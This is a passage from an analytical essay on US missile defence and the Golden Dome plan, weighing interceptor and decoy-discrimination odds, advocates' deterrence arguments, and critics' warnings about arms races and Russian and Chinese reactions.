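Flight tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because the agency has fired more than one interceptor at a target only once. The true chance that at least one of four interceptors hits could be anywhere from 55%, the rate for a single shot, to 96%, the rate if the four shots were independent. It could be below 55% if the attacker's decoys differ from those in the tests.

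Using different kinds of interceptor protects better than firing more of the same kind. Wilkening calculates that two layers, each stopping 97% of warheads, would together stop about 99.9%, enough for a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. But he assumes that the layers don't fail for the same reason, and notes that there are few ways to test this under realistic conditions. The Navy's ship-based interceptors would meet the same threat cloud in space as those in Alaska. The Army's THAAD system would add more variety because it can also strike inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind, but it can defend only small areas.

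### Nearly perfect, or good enough to cause doubt

How good the classifier must be depends on what the defence is for. The American Physical Society holds that a defence against nuclear missiles "provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", since one warhead on a city would be a catastrophe. It contrasts this with Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when it estimates that Israel, the United States and their partners stopped 60 to 80% of the ballistic missiles that were still on course. That could count as a success because the missiles carried conventional explosives.

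This standard is very hard for a classifier to meet. For a 95% chance of stopping all of ten warheads, the classifier could miss at most one warhead in about 195, even if the interceptors never failed. If the defence fired four interceptors at each object to allow for failures, 44 interceptors would cover 11 objects. With 100 decoys accompanying the ten warheads, the classifier could then mistake only one decoy for a warhead.

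The Pentagon once accepted a lower standard. Wilkening writes that in the 1990s it aimed for 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack of up to 20 warheads. He calculates that this left roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one of 20 warheads would land.

Advocates of limited defence do not think it has to be near-perfect. In *‘First, we will defend the homeland’*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Soofer (2025) argues that its purpose is to create enough doubt about an attack's success to deter the attacker, with the threat of retaliation still in place. Like Peters of the Heritage Foundation, Soofer worries about small strikes meant to frighten the United States into backing down. He adds that allies might stop relying on a country that was so easy to intimidate. He would build a layered defence able to handle about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads, and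 accepts that some would get through.

*Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) makes a similar case. David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute that favours stronger nuclear forces and defences. He argues that defences would complicate an attacker's planning, make nuclear threats less useful, and save lives if deterrence failed through accident or miscalculation. He cites a bipartisan commission that advised Congress in 2023 to seek defences against "coercive attacks by Russia and China".

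The invented case partly supports each side. Against a single warhead with ten decoys, the strict classifier and independent shots stop the warhead 91% of the time, using about eight interceptors. A government thinking of firing one missile to frighten Washington would probably fail and would still face retaliation, so the defence can deter such an attack without a perfect classifier. Against five warheads, however, the same defence leaves a 37% chance that at least one gets through. Soofer hopes that defences will give presidents more freedom to act in a crisis, but few presidents would find those odds reassuring.

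The attacker's doubt also depends on what it believes about the defence. A government that has tested its decoys, or thinks it knows how the American classifier works, may not share the Pentagon's estimate of the odds, and the public test record would do little to change its mind. But an attacker's uncertainty about secret software helps the defence even if that software is mediocre. Neither side has evidence of how foreign leaders weigh these things.

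Defending against the 100 warheads in Soofer's figure would still require good sorting. If each warhead came with ten decoys, a defence using the strict classifier would fire about 780 interceptors, and about nine warheads would get through even if the shots were independent. With the loose classifier, it would fire about 2,000. Adding layers that intercept during boost or near the target would reduce these numbers, which is why Soofer wants several layers. He estimates that his near-term proposals would cost an extra four to five billion dollars a year, but that wouldn't buy hundreds more ground-based interceptors at today's price.

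Protecting nuclear forces is easier than protecting cities. Soofer would also place defences around missile fields, bombers and command posts, so that an enemy could never be confident of destroying them all. These defences would succeed if enough weapons survived to retaliate, so they could miss some warheads. They could also wait for the atmosphere to remove light decoys, because they would cover only a few small areas.

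### How rivals respond

Critics say this calculation leaves out how rivals would respond. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that even a defence that doesn't work makes the United States less safe. Before it can protect anyone, an ambitious project with a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars gives rivals reason to add warheads and build weapons that avoid it.

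A response of this kind could quickly overtake improvements in sorting. If the attacker in the invented case doubled its warheads to ten and its decoys to 100, the strict classifier's list would also double and would require 78 interceptors. To get back to 39, the defence would have to reject every decoy.

In *Missile Defense Strategy, Policies, and Programs* (2021), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a Senate subcommittee that defences also make crises more dangerous. He said Chinese strategists feared that an American strike would destroy most of their missiles and the defence would then stop the few that were left. For example, a country with 100 warheads has little to fear from a defence that can stop ten, but if a first strike might leave it with only ten, the same defence could take away its power to retaliate. The country would then have a reason to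 fire early in a crisis or to build many more missiles in peacetime. Better discrimination would strengthen this fear, because a good classifier works best against small attacks, such as one launched with the missiles that survive a first strike.

Soofer replies that history doesn't support the arms-race argument. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and American and Russian deployed strategic forces then shrank by about two-thirds. Russia keeps 68 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, more interceptors than the United States has to defend its whole territory, and China is building defences too. Soofer suspects that Russian and Chinese complaints are partly posturing. Trachtenberg likewise calls the idea of an automatic "action-reaction" cycle a fallacy.

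The reductions after 2002 are good evidence that defences don't make an arms race inevitable. But for much of that time a treaty limited both arsenals, and the United States built only 44 interceptors. Neither condition holds for Golden Dome. The New START treaty, the last agreement limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia can now load more warheads on its existing missiles, which would be its fastest response. Lamb and Grego say it may do so but don't report that it has.

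Some rival weapons are clearly connected to American defences. When President Putin presented six new weapons in March 2018, he blamed the American withdrawal from the treaty. By Panda's count, five of them either evade midcourse defences or help other weapons to do so. One of the five, the Avangard, is a warhead that glides too low for the interceptors in Alaska to reach, and Russia had deployed it by 2021.

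China's motives are harder to tell apart. The American Physical Society suggests China's several hundred new missile silos may be meant to make a disarming American strike more difficult. The United States was also planning to equip about 60 warships for missile defence, and they could carry hundreds of interceptors. Panda says Beijing worries about precise conventional weapons as well as missile defence. Soofer points to experts who think politics explains the silos and Putin's weapons better than strategy does.

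None of these programmes can be a response to Golden Dome, because they all began before 2025. Major weapons take so long to develop that the present American plan would barely have affected rivals' arsenals yet. The main change since 2025 has been in what governments say. On 8 May 2025 China and Russia called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports that they accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first and said this created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to arms control.

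China and Russia repeated the charge a year later. After Xi Jinping and Putin met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, their statement called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026) adds that Xi had hosted President Trump only a week earlier. Such statements show that both governments want the world to see the programme as a provocation, but they are weaker evidence of what either is building in response.

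Soofer thought Russia and China might extend their own defences instead of adding warheads. If Reuters is right that a Chinese satellite fired at a missile in October 2026, China may be exploring that option as well, though the test alone doesn't show that China is responding to the American programme.

Secrecy makes reassurance harder. Soofer wants Washington to share its plans with Moscow and Beijing, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has refused even the Congressional Budget Office's requests for briefings. Guetlein's stated priorities are close to what advocates of limited defence want, but the president's order covers attacks by major powers, and a cautious foreign planner would prepare for the broader defence in the order. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, a Carnegie study, Zhao (2026) sees widening gaps in perception as shaping the nuclear relationship between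 China and the United States more than deliberate design does.

*Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recommended only about 20 interceptors to avoid alarming the larger powers. At four per object, 20 interceptors cover five objects, so a defence that small would need a very good classifier or an attacker without decoys. Poorer sorting would require more interceptors, which rivals would see as a greater threat to their own deterrents.

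Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, but Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Golden Dome has therefore not prevented talks, as the 2025 statement implied it might, but the three governments have not yet agreed on any limit that could keep warhead numbers from growing faster than the defence's ability to find them.
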